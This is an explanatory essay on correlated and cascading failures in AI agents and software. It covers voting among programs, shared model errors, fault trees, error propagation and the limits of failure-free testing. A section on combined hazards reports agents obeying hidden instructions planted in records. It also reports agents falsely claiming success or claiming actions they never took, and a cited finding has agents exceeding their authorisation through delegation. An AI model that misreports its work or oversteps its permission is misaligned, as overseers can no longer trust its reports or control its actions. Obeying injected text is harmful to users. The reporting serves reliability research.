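In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on the million inputs that followed. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

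The most common mistake was again geometric. Two of the launch conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle. Agents built on different companies' models made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages.

Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three, across all 17,296 possible trios. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because one very bad program failed 10,469 times and accounts for 218 of the 387. Without it, a single program would average 173 failures. Outvoting one bad program is a real benefit, but voting did much less about the shared geometric mistake. The worst trio failed 419 times, which was also the number of inputs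 on which two or more programs failed together within each language.

Ron and colleagues also report that 11,844 trios had no failures. Of these, 10,296 had at least two perfect programs, which guarantees a correct majority vote. Only the other 1,500 or so avoided failure because their members failed on different inputs.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues reported results for twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, that share was only 24%. Mixing programming languages helped a little, and mixing prompt styles hardly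 helped.

No combination beat the best single model. The strongest pair reached 97%, while GPT-OSS, one of the two, reached 98% alone. Different failure patterns could also share a cause. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different ways, but most relied on the same faulty shortcut, which used a grid's overall dimensions and ignored how its values were arranged. Counting distinct failure patterns would have greatly overestimated the diversity.

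The independence benchmark in this study treats all tests of the same kind as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee showed that uneven difficulty alone can produce shared failures, so the missing 56% does not have to come from anything peculiar to language models. Someone deciding whether to pay for five programs can expect the same gain whatever the cause.

### Changing the model, the vendor or the evidence

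These studies compared existing programs, whereas Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, deliberately varied how much two agents had in common. Their main experiment, in August 2026, had 18,000 missions, such as checking a refund against company policy or a payment against a limit. One agent worked on each mission and handed its output to a second, and ordinary code scored both.

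In 6,000 of the missions, both agents ran on Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The first failed 39.4% of the time and the second 37.2%. At least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those, or 90.0%. If the agents had failed independently at the same rates, both would have failed on about 24% of the missions where at least one did.

| Second agent | Both fail, as a share of missions where either fails | Log odds ratio |
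|---|---|---|
| Same model | 90.0% | 6.66 |
| Different model, same vendor | 73.6% | 4.88 |
| Different model, different vendor | 79.5% | 4.67 |

Changing the model reduced the overlap but left most of it. Changing the vendor as well made no clear difference. The percentage overlap was higher with a different vendor, but the second agent in the same-vendor condition was a weaker model that often failed alone, which lowers the percentage even if the two agents' failures are just as closely associated. The log odds ratio, which is zero when failures are independent, is less sensitive to such differences, and its two lower values in the table are too close to tell apart. Each condition used only one pair of models, so the experiment can't rule out a vendor effect in other pairs.

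Some of the 90% may come from errors the second agent picked up from the first one's output. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore ran smaller experiments in which the agents never saw each other's output. Two copies of the same model still had an overlap of about 83%.

The agents in the main experiment failed far more often than a useful product would. When a much stronger model, Grok 4.5, went first, it failed on only 33 of 1,901 missions and the overlap was 29%, but the second agent also failed on all 33. The 90% figure shouldn't be applied to strong models, though the association remained with Grok 4.5.

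Dependence between agents' failures is harmful when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes, but it helps when both have to succeed. In the same-model condition, both agents succeeded on 59.7% of missions, compared with the 38.1% expected if their successes were independent.

Some other evidence suggests that changing vendors is a weak guarantee of independence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and one with 71. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose wrong answers at random. A model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

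Models from the same company agreed more, but so did models with higher accuracy, even across companies. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. Any mistakes in the answer key would also contribute, because accurate models would give the same right answer and all be marked wrong.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, which seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding. But Nogueira's team measured whether two programs failed the same tests, while Kim's team measured whether two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Stronger models may avoid the simple mistakes that weaker ones share and still agree with each other on the hardest questions. Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear which pattern applies to them.

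Even unrelated models can fail together if they rely on the same information. Suppose five agents review a proposal to delete a backup database, and three approvals are enough. If three of them check the same monitoring feed and it wrongly shows that the backup is unused, that one fault can get the deletion approved. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, measure this weakness by the smallest number of underlying faults that could reach enough reviewers to approve an action. In this example, that number is one.

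Adding more reviewers while still requiring three approvals cannot raise the number of faults needed for a wrong approval, because the same three reviewers can still approve the action, but replacing the feed they share can. Suppose two approvals out of three are required. If three copies of one model check separate sources, two sources must be faulty for a wrong action to be approved, whereas one faulty source is enough if three different models all check it. The copies are still exposed to any weakness in their shared model, which this count leaves out unless someone lists it as a possible fault. He and Yu support the idea with proofs and simulations. They have also published 120 tasks for testing it on real models, but report no results from such models.

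### Reliability claims without independence

Knowing how often each agent fails is enough to put limits on how often a majority vote fails, even without knowing how often the agents fail together. If three agents each fail on 5% of inputs, the vote fails on between 0% and 7.5% of inputs. It never fails if no two agents fail on the same input. It fails most often when exactly two agents share every failure, because each of the three possible pairs then fails on 2.5% of inputs, for a total of 7.5%.

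These limits are often too wide to be useful. If four agents each succeed 75% of the time and the task needs all of them, the chance of success could be anywhere from 0% to 75%. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range with records of which agents succeeded on the same missions. Four agents can succeed or fail in 16 patterns. A computer finds the lowest and highest chance that all four succeed, considering every set of probabilities for those patterns that matches the measured rates.

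They applied this to 717 missions with four copies of one model. The success rates of single agents and pairs gave a range of 50.8% to 55.7%. Adding the rates for groups of three narrowed it to 52.7% to 53.4%, which contains the observed rate of 53.3%. These ranges assume the measured rates are exact. After allowing for sampling error, they could guarantee with 95% confidence a rate of at least 24.6% with pairs and 41.2% with groups of three.

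The guarantee is far below the observed rate because it allows for every kind of dependence that fits the data. Here, counting the missions on which all four succeeded would support a lower limit of about 50%. The method is useful when nobody has run the complete system but smaller groups of its agents have worked on the same missions.

A more familiar approach assumes a particular form of dependence and fits it to the data. The standard model assumes that one hidden factor with a bell-shaped distribution makes all the components more or less likely to fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues show how this can go wrong. In their example, three components each succeed 60% of the time, and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. The standard model implies that all three succeed together 39.2% of the time, but a different joint distribution with the same rates for single components and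 pairs gives only 33.0%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated data from the second distribution, fitted the standard model and calculated a lower limit that should have been correct 95% of the time. It was correct 36% of the time with 250 missions and 1% of the time with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the estimate around 39.2%, which was too high. No check on single components or pairs could reveal the problem, but recording how often all three succeed together would. They chose the second distribution because it was the worst case, so the simulation doesn't show how often real agents would produce such an error.

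### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence in favour of voting. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheap model that was already far from the best available, completed every move correctly.

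Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. The software kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer wins with probability

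p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Suppose a model is right 99.9% of the time on every step. Without voting, its chance of completing a million steps without an error is practically zero. If the model votes on each step and the winning answer needs a lead of two votes, the chance is 35%. With a lead of three, it is 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so long tasks need few extra votes per step. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three.

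This calculation assumes that repeated answers to the same step are independent and that all steps are equally easy. Meyerson and colleagues tested the first assumption by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and found no step that it got wrong both times. On the full task, the first two answers should both have been wrong on one or two steps at most, but they were both wrong on many more when the software accepted every answer.

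Discarding suspect answers solved most of the problem. The model's error rate rose from around one in 1,000 to around one in ten when its answer ran beyond about 700 tokens, and badly formatted answers also tended to contain mistakes. The software discarded both kinds and queried the model again. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting. That step was evidently much harder than the others, but the right answer was still likely enough to win the vote.

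Voting fails on steps where the model is more likely to make one particular mistake than to give the right answer. *LEAD* (2026) tested the same voting rule, with a lead of three, on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two sets of pieces swap places along a row. On the hard steps, the model kept choosing the same wrong move, and more votes did not help. According to the formula, if a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, voting selects the right answer 23% of the time with a lead of three and only 1.7% of the time with a lead of ten. A few steps below 50% are enough to ruin the task, even when average accuracy across all steps is high.

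The Towers of Hanoi was also unusually suitable in other ways. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model never had to work out the steps. A short description of the disks contained everything the model needed to know about earlier moves. Each position had only one correct move under that strategy, so the software could tally votes by counting exact matches.

Debugging a large program usually has none of these features. Nobody can list the steps in advance, the right change may depend on a decision from hours earlier, and two good repairs can be written differently. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but its mistakes would then affect the vote at every step it handled. Voting on small steps is most promising for long, routine procedures with known instructions, such as transferring records between systems.

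### One model in 10,000 deployments

Companies also run many copies of one model without having the copies vote. Suppose 10,000 businesses use the same model, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day. The expected number of failures is ten a day, whether or not the failures are independent.

If the copies fail independently, the daily number of failures usually stays between about four and sixteen. The chance of more than 30 in a day is below one in ten million, and thousands would never happen in practice. A shared trigger might instead cause all 10,000 copies to fail on one day in 1,000, with no failures on any other day, which still averages ten failures a day.

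Copies of a model that vote on an answer all receive the same input, but copies used by different businesses mostly receive different inputs, so a hard input normally affects only the business that sent it. Copies at many businesses fail together only if something reaches many of them at once, such as a date that the model mishandles, a faulty update from the vendor or a misleading web page that thousands of agents read on the same morning.

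Even a small amount of dependence matters at this scale. If any two of n copies have a correlation ρ between their failures, the variance of the total is

n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 10,000 copies, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation of daily failures from about 3 to about 32. This correlation would be very hard to detect by testing two copies side by side, since both would fail on the same day only about once in 91,000 days.

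Past records can also be falsely reassuring. With a beta factor of 0.2, the shared trigger would occur on one day in 5,000, or about once in 14 years. On all other days, about eight deployments would fail independently. A company that watched all 10,000 deployments for a year would have a 93% chance of never seeing the trigger, in which case its records would look just like those of a system with only independent failures and a slightly lower failure rate.

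If two models each ran in half of the deployments, a fault in only one of them would cause at most 5,000 failures. Using two models would not help against a web page that misleads both. Releasing each update to 100 businesses first would limit the damage from a bad one, as long as the fault appears before everyone else receives the update.

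## How failures spread between components and agents

In a cascade, one failure causes the next. For example, an ordering agent records a price of £10 as £100, and a payment agent then pays £100. Correcting the record before payment would prevent the second failure. Failures can also share a cause, as when a faulty update reaches many copies of a model and they fail together. If both agents had copied the price from the same wrong list, correcting the ordering agent's record would not stop the payment agent from overpaying.

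Cascading failures and common-cause failures look alike in a log, and they can occur together. When Bhardwaj and colleagues kept two copies of a model from seeing each other's output, the copies still failed together nearly as often, so most of the joint failures probably had a common cause.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works back to its causes. Any one of the causes joined by an OR gate is enough to produce the outcome, while causes joined by an AND gate must all occur. An event tree works forwards from a first failure and branches according to whether each safeguard works. For example, if an automatic check misses 20% of an agent's wrong payments, and a human reviewer misses half of the ones the check missed, 10% of the wrong payments go out.

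*Towards Reliability/Security Risk Metrics for Large-Scale Networked Infrastructures* (Marbukh, 2022) applies the same logic to a break-in on a small computer network. The attacker can reach a database machine directly, with a 72% chance of success, or through another server, with a 54% chance. The chance that at least one route works is 87%. The attacker then needs one more exploit, which works 10% of the time, so the overall risk is 8.7%. The calculation assumes that each exploit succeeds or fails independently.

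A fault tree also requires that no failure be among its own causes. Suppose two servers share the work, and neither can handle the full load alone, so each crashes if the other does. "Both running" and "both down" are each consistent with these rules, so the tree has no single answer to calculate. Marbukh argues that conventional fault trees therefore do not describe cascades in large networks, where failures feed back on one another. An engineer can remove the loop by modeling the servers minute by minute, but the tree then grows with every minute modeled.

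### How far a cascade goes

The simplest model of a cascade is a branching process, in which each failure directly causes m others on average. The first failure causes m more, those cause m² more, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

This gives 2 failures at m = 0.5 and 10 at m = 0.9. When m is above 1, a cascade has some chance of growing until there are no components left to affect.

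Individual cascades vary widely around this average. The table uses a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, for the number of further failures that each failure directly causes.

| m | Expected total | First failures that cause no others | Cascades with at least 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | fewer than one in ten billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1.7% |
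| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 7% |

Let m be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. At m = 0.9, a team that has seen 20 cascades has a 70% chance of never having seen one with 100 failures. When m is close to 1, small errors in estimating it also cause large errors in the expected size of a cascade. If m could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, the expected total ranges from 7 to 20 failures.

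When m is below 1, it also equals the share of all failures that were caused by an earlier failure. At m = 0.9, for example, an average cascade consists of one initial failure and nine that follow from it. Anyone who could reliably tell initial failures from triggered ones could therefore estimate m by counting them.

### When each failure adds load

The branching process assumes that m stays the same throughout a cascade. In a power grid, m rises because the current from a failed line moves to the remaining lines and pushes them closer to their limits. Suppose ten identical lines can each carry 100 megawatts and share the load equally. At 85 megawatts each, the grid survives one failure, since the other nine lines then carry 94 each. A second failure pushes the remaining eight to 106, and they all fail. At 95 megawatts each, a single failure brings down the grid.

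Years of isolated failures at 85 megawatts would give an estimated m of zero, so the failure record alone is a poor guide. An engineer also needs to know how much spare capacity the grid had. Software can behave the same way, for example when agents keep retrying a slow tool and add to its load.

In Marbukh's model, a component is much more likely to be down once a certain number of its neighbours are down. Suppose each component has ten neighbours, and has a 1.8% chance of being down when fewer than three neighbours are down and a 90% chance otherwise. His equation has two stable solutions, one with about 2% of the components down and one with about 90% down. The system normally stays in the healthy state near 2%, but if something takes out more than about 13% of the components at once, it moves to the 90% state. If the 1.8% chance rises to 5%, the healthy state disappears.

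Marbukh points out that competition pushes operators towards this kind of boundary, because spare capacity costs money. His paper describes work in progress and replaces each neighbour's state with an average over the whole system. He leaves applying the method to real infrastructure for later research.

### Errors that raise the rate of later errors

Logs usually show when each error occurred but not what caused it. Statisticians can model such records with a point process, which gives the rate of errors at every moment. In the type known as a Hawkes process, each error raises the rate of later ones, and the increase then fades:

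λ(t) = μ + Σ α exp(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the background rate, and the sum runs over earlier errors, which occurred at times tᵢ. Each error initially raises the rate by α, and β sets how quickly the increase fades. An error directly triggers α/β others on average, and this average is the m of the branching process.

*A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted this idea to the perception system of a self-driving car. One module detects objects in camera images, another detects them in laser scans, and a third combines the results to locate each object on the road. A module makes a primary error by itself, such as missing a car in a clear image, and a propagated error because of bad input from an earlier stage. In the model, each module makes primary errors at a constant rate, and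 only errors from the stage immediately before it can raise its total error rate.

The model assigns each error a probability of being primary. If a module makes 0.5 primary errors per second, and recent upstream errors currently add another 0.3 per second, the next error has a 62.5% chance (0.5/0.8) of being primary.

The data came from a driving simulator. The researchers injected errors into the two detection modules at rates based on published tests in snow, rain and fog, up to 60% in fog. They ran each of seven scenarios 30 times, for 200 seconds per run. They trained the model on the first 180 seconds and used it to predict the number of errors in the last 20. They compared its predictions with those of three standard reliability models that do not account for propagation.

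When bad weather lasted for the whole run, all the models predicted about equally well. When it came and went, the propagation model predicted significantly better, although the paper shows the difference only in a graph. It is fairly clear why the simplest competitor, which assumes a constant rate, did worse. Only 80 of the first 180 seconds had injected errors, but all of the last 20 did, so a constant rate would be too low. The comparison shows that information about upstream errors is useful, but not that the model correctly identifies which errors propagated. A simpler model that knew when the weather was bad might have predicted just as well.

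Outside a simulator, the model could also misclassify a common cause as a cascade. If fog impairs two stages directly, their errors rise together, and a model with a constant primary rate will attribute some of the later stage's extra errors to the earlier stage.

In a separate test on artificial data, each upstream error triggered 0.3 downstream errors on average, and the full method estimated 0.295. To save computing time, Pan, Zhang and colleagues also cut the record into pieces and analysed each one separately. With 500 pieces, the estimate fell to 0.25 because some errors were in a different piece from their cause. Anyone who analyses agents' logs one session at a time could underestimate propagation in the same way.

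### Chains, hubs and groups of agents

How errors spread among language-model agents depends on which agents pass information to which others. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan and colleagues warn that a chain of agents can lose evidence through repeated summaries, a coordinator can become a single point of failure, and a closely connected group can reach a false consensus.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, examine when a chain of agents is worth its losses. They cite a proof that no network of agents can beat one decision-maker with the same information unless the network receives new information from outside. The proof assumes that the single decision-maker uses all its information, however much it has, but real models tend to become less accurate as their context fills. Handing the work to a fresh agent clears the context, but the summary may omit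 something the new agent needs.

Anchan and Sen illustrate the trade-off with an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. They assume each handoff loses something essential 2% of the time. A single agent's chance of an error per step starts at about 1% and reaches 19% by the hundredth transaction. The table applies their formulas to these assumed values.

| Transactions | One agent does everything | New agent every five steps | New agent every step |
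|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% | 75% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% | 5% |

The percentages are the chance of finishing without an error. Dividing the work helps on long ledgers, but handing over at every step removes much of that benefit.

They then tested the idea on a ledger task with a real model. They measured how accuracy fell as one agent's context grew, and estimated how much a handoff hurt performance by comparing runs that continued with runs that passed to a fresh agent. From these figures they predicted that five-step agents would start to do better at about 10 transactions. The five-step agents did better at 20, 50 and 100, and their success rates were within 9 percentage points of the predictions. The test used one model and one task, and included no runs short enough to show where the advantage begins.

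When agents pass a task along a chain, they can lose track of what the user permitted as well as of the facts. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents exceeded their authorisation more often as tasks passed through more layers of delegation, even when they completed more of the tasks. Pan and colleagues recommend checking every important action against the user's original permission instead of a summary of it.

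A single value of m can be misleading when the system has a hub. Suppose ten workers report to one coordinator. A worker's error misleads the coordinator 5% of the time, while a coordinator's error misleads each worker 80% of the time. On average, a worker's error then directly causes 0.05 further errors, and a coordinator's causes 8. The average over all eleven agents is 0.77, which is far from both values. In Wang and colleagues' study, the content filter that stopped the coordinating agent caused a failure at a hub.

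When every agent in a group reads all the others' answers, a shared weakness and a cascade can reinforce each other. Several agents make the same mistake for the same reason, and their agreement then persuades the rest. Anchan and Sen cite research that found that debate between agents with correlated errors converges on shared mistakes. Pan and colleagues suggest collecting every agent's answer before any agent sees the others. This prevents the persuasion but not the original shared mistake.

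Researchers have begun to measure these effects by injecting faults into teams of agents and recording how far the faults spread. Nobody appears to have estimated m for agents in real use. Pan and colleagues report that the literature still lacks a long-running field log suitable for estimating it, with records of exposure, handoffs, checks and how the agents were connected.

### Several hazards at once

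Failures can also combine when neither causes the other. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested this with 618 tasks in a simulated set of everyday apps, such as email and payments. They added up to four hazards to each task:

- someone other than the user asks the agent to change the task
- text hidden in a record tells the agent to do something unrelated
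- a message asks for a change in an app outside the task
- a tool returns an error without saying whether the agent's action went through

Sixteen models each attempted the tasks with no hazards, with each hazard alone and with all the hazards together. The average success rate fell from 69.5% with no hazards to 31.3% with all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56.0% and GPT-6 Astra from 90.8% to 72.5%.

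| Method | Success rate with all hazards |
|---|---|
| Subtract the four separate losses | 2% |
| Multiply, as if the losses were independent | about 21% |
| Observed | 31% |

The hazards did less damage together than either calculation predicts because they often ruined the same tasks. Fixing one hazard might therefore save fewer tasks than that hazard ruins on its own, since another hazard would still ruin some of them.

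Of the failures that Lia and Roy Dipta recorded with all the hazards present, 18.9% appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs. They call this an upper bound because they could not always observe what had happened. Chance probably inflates it too. An agent that obeys the unauthorised request half the time, whatever else is present, will sometimes obey it in the combined run and refuse it in the single-hazard run, which would look like an interaction between hazards even though there was none. Repeating each condition many times would show how much of the 18.9% is due to chance.

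The share of runs in which an agent falsely claimed success, or claimed an action it never took, rose from 27.4% without hazards to 61.4% with all of them. The unauthorised request alone brought the figure to 59.3%, so the rise is little evidence about the effect of combining hazards. Most of the increase came from agents having more failures to misreport, since they claimed success after 81% of their failures without hazards and 88% with all of them. False reports make cascades more likely because the next agent or person will act as if the work is done.

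The ambiguous tool error gives a rough measurement of how often one failure causes the next in a cascade. When it was the only hazard, agents mishandled it in 49.7% of runs, usually by repeating the action without checking whether the first attempt had worked. In about two-fifths of those cases the action took effect twice, such as a bill being paid twice. In most of the others, a simple check in the app blocked the repeat. So roughly one error in five led to a duplicate. That share would be lower for tool errors in general, because the researchers chose actions for which a repeat could matter.

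### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A part can fail harmlessly if the system stops in time, and parts that all meet their specifications can cause an accident together.

One of Leveson's examples is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. It sailed with its bow doors open because the crew member who should have closed them was asleep. The captain couldn't see the doors and had no indicator light. Water then spread across the car deck, which had no dividing walls so that vehicles could drive on and off easily. A sister ship had once made the crossing safely with its doors open. Leveson argues that the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour and the schedule each made reasonable decisions with the information they had, but did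 not know how those decisions would combine.

Pan and colleagues give a clearer example of an accident without a failed component than the ferry, where a crew member did fail to do his job. A maintenance assistant retrieves a procedure that a newer version has replaced, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The search tool finds a relevant document, the model summarises it accurately, and the technician follows the instructions.

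A reliability engineer could count this as a failure of the search tool if someone had written down a requirement that it return the current version. Leveson argues that testing each part against its own requirements will not reveal a requirement that everyone forgot. To find it, someone has to start from the harm, in this case a technician following outdated instructions, and ask what would prevent it.

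She also warns that the choice of a "root cause" is partly arbitrary. After a DC-10 airliner's cargo door opened in flight in 1972, the manufacturer blamed the baggage handler and did not correct the design. In 1974 a cargo door opened on another DC-10, and 346 people died. Estimates of m have a similar problem, because someone must decide which failure caused which.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) favors removing hazards and loosening the connections between parts over adding redundancy. Air traffic control, for instance, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake before it causes an accident. A delay before an agent makes an irreversible payment would likewise leave time to correct a mistake.

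Leveson's method models a system as layers of control that include managers and regulators as well as machines. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends this approach for AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites one application of it to an AI system, which found causes that unstructured analysis might miss, although unstructured analysis is a weak baseline. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the method works for systems that learn from examples instead of following a specified procedure. It also reports Leveson's view that the probability of an accident is unknowable.

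Probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate the chance and severity of accidents, depends on such probabilities. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) concede that fault trees and component failure rates can be inadequate for AI, because engineers can't easily divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may find new ways to fail. They still think estimates are worth making. Their method traces how a system's abilities could lead to harm in the wider world, looks for interactions along the way, and places each risk in a broad band, such as one spanning a factor of ten. It also covers harm that occurs without any component failing, when a system succeeds at something nobody wanted.

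Broad probability bands reflect uncertainty, but they widen quickly when multiplied. If an accident requires three steps, and the top of each step's probability band is ten times the bottom, the top of the combined band is 1,000 times the bottom. Such an estimate can help people decide which risks to examine first, but it can't support a claim that an accident will happen less than once in a million uses. In the maintenance example, people don't need an estimate to justify requiring the assistant to confirm that a procedure is current before showing it, but deciding how much to spend on enforcing that rule requires at least a rough idea of how often outdated procedures turn up and how much damage they do.

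## How much failure-free testing can prove

To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers must run it about three million times without a failure. The result holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use, and if the system behaves the same way after testing as it did during the tests.

### The rule of three

If a system fails on each demand with probability p, and demands are independent, the chance of n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

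(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system handles n demands without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 1% after 300 demands and 0.01% after 30,000. A system with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one failure occurs during the test, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

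A system has to be much better than the bound to have a good chance of passing. Suppose a buyer wants a failure rate below 0.1% and so asks for 3,000 demands without a failure. A system that fails once in 3,000 demands is three times better than required, but it passes only 37% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it must fail no more than about once in 28,000 demands.

The tests must also match the operational profile. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester would measure 94% accuracy with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% with 100 cats and 900 dogs. With the actual mix of cats and dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. A bad mix is harder to notice in a failure-free test, because every category scores 100%. If the test leaves out a kind of request that makes up 1% of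 use, the system could fail on every such request, and no number of other tests would reveal it.

### Many variants of a few questions

Test writers often build large tests from templates, for example by changing the names and numbers in a maths problem. A model that mishandles one variant will probably mishandle others. If each template has m variants, and failures within a template have correlation ρ, the effective number of tests is

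n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 300 templates, 100 variants of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 tests are equivalent to about 594 independent tests (30,000/50.5). The table applies the formula to other designs with the same correlation.

| Templates | Variants of each | Total tests | Effective number | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 30,000 | 5,455 | 0.05% |
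| 300 | 100 | 30,000 | 594 | 0.5% |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 545 | 0.6% |

Removing nine-tenths of the variants from the 300 templates hardly changes the bound, so a tester with a limited budget should write more templates.

The formula comes from the variance of an average and is only approximate for a clean test. It works well if a model that mishandles a template fails on half of its variants. The model then mishandles a share 2p of templates, and testing 100 variants of each template is almost certain to expose the fault. The chance of a clean test is (1 − 2p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.5%. If the model fails on nearly every variant of some templates and hardly any variants of others, the same correlation can give a bound of about 0.2%. In the worst case, all variants of a template succeed or fail together, so the test is equivalent to only 300 demands and the bound is 1%.

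A clean test can't show which of these is right, because it contains no failures to compare. Testers have to estimate the correlation from other evidence, such as failures of an earlier version of the model.

### A billion hours without a failure

A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this target is less strict than it sounds. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

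Under the rule of three, demonstrating this rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine. In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli analyzed a stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system that just met that target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to occur.

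Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but take little time to test. If a test takes a tenth of a second, the same target requires about 1.3 years of testing for a system that gets one input a day, and 16 days for one that gets one a month. A flight controller processes at least ten inputs a second, so the exception doesn't shorten its testing. Many uses of language models are closer to the slow case, because a company can run thousands of separate requests in parallel.

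Checking the answers may then become the main difficulty. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a retrospective on their earlier paper, says that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt had shifted to the test software and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether an output is correct. For a language model, the oracle may be a tired person or another language model. If it catches each failure 80% of the time, independently, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. If it always misses a certain kind of failure, running more tests will not reveal failures of that kind.

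Redundancy does not avoid the problem either. Butler and Finelli consider a system that takes a majority vote among three programs, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the programs failed independently, two would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But if the true rate were one joint failure in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably not include one. The engineers might then conclude that the programs fail independently and underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

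### From a clean record to a forecast

A 95% bound doesn't give the chance that the system will get through its next 1,000 hours. Calculating that requires a prior, which is a set of beliefs about the failure rate before the test. Littlewood and Strigini assumed a constant failure rate λ and began with a flat prior, which treats every value of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the updated distribution of λ is t₀ exp(−λt₀). Averaging the survival probability exp(−λt) over it gives

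P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 91% chance of surviving another 100 hours, a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000.

Littlewood and Strigini themselves call this prior "rather unrealistic", since few engineers would find a million failures an hour as plausible as one a year. They therefore also asked how confident an engineer would have to be before testing to reach a strong conclusion afterwards. In one of their examples, she wants to be able to give the system a 50% chance of surviving another million hours after it has run for 1,000 hours without failure. She must already have given it a 46% chance of surviving a million hours before the test, which raises her estimate by only four percentage points.

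Confidence could also come from the developer's record. If a developer's last n products all met the target and the next is comparable, Littlewood and Strigini estimate its chance of success as (n + 1)/(n + 2), assuming no prior information about that chance. After ten successes, the estimate is about 92%. An 8% chance of missing the target is far too high for a claim about billions of hours, and a new AI model may differ too much from its predecessor for the formula to apply.

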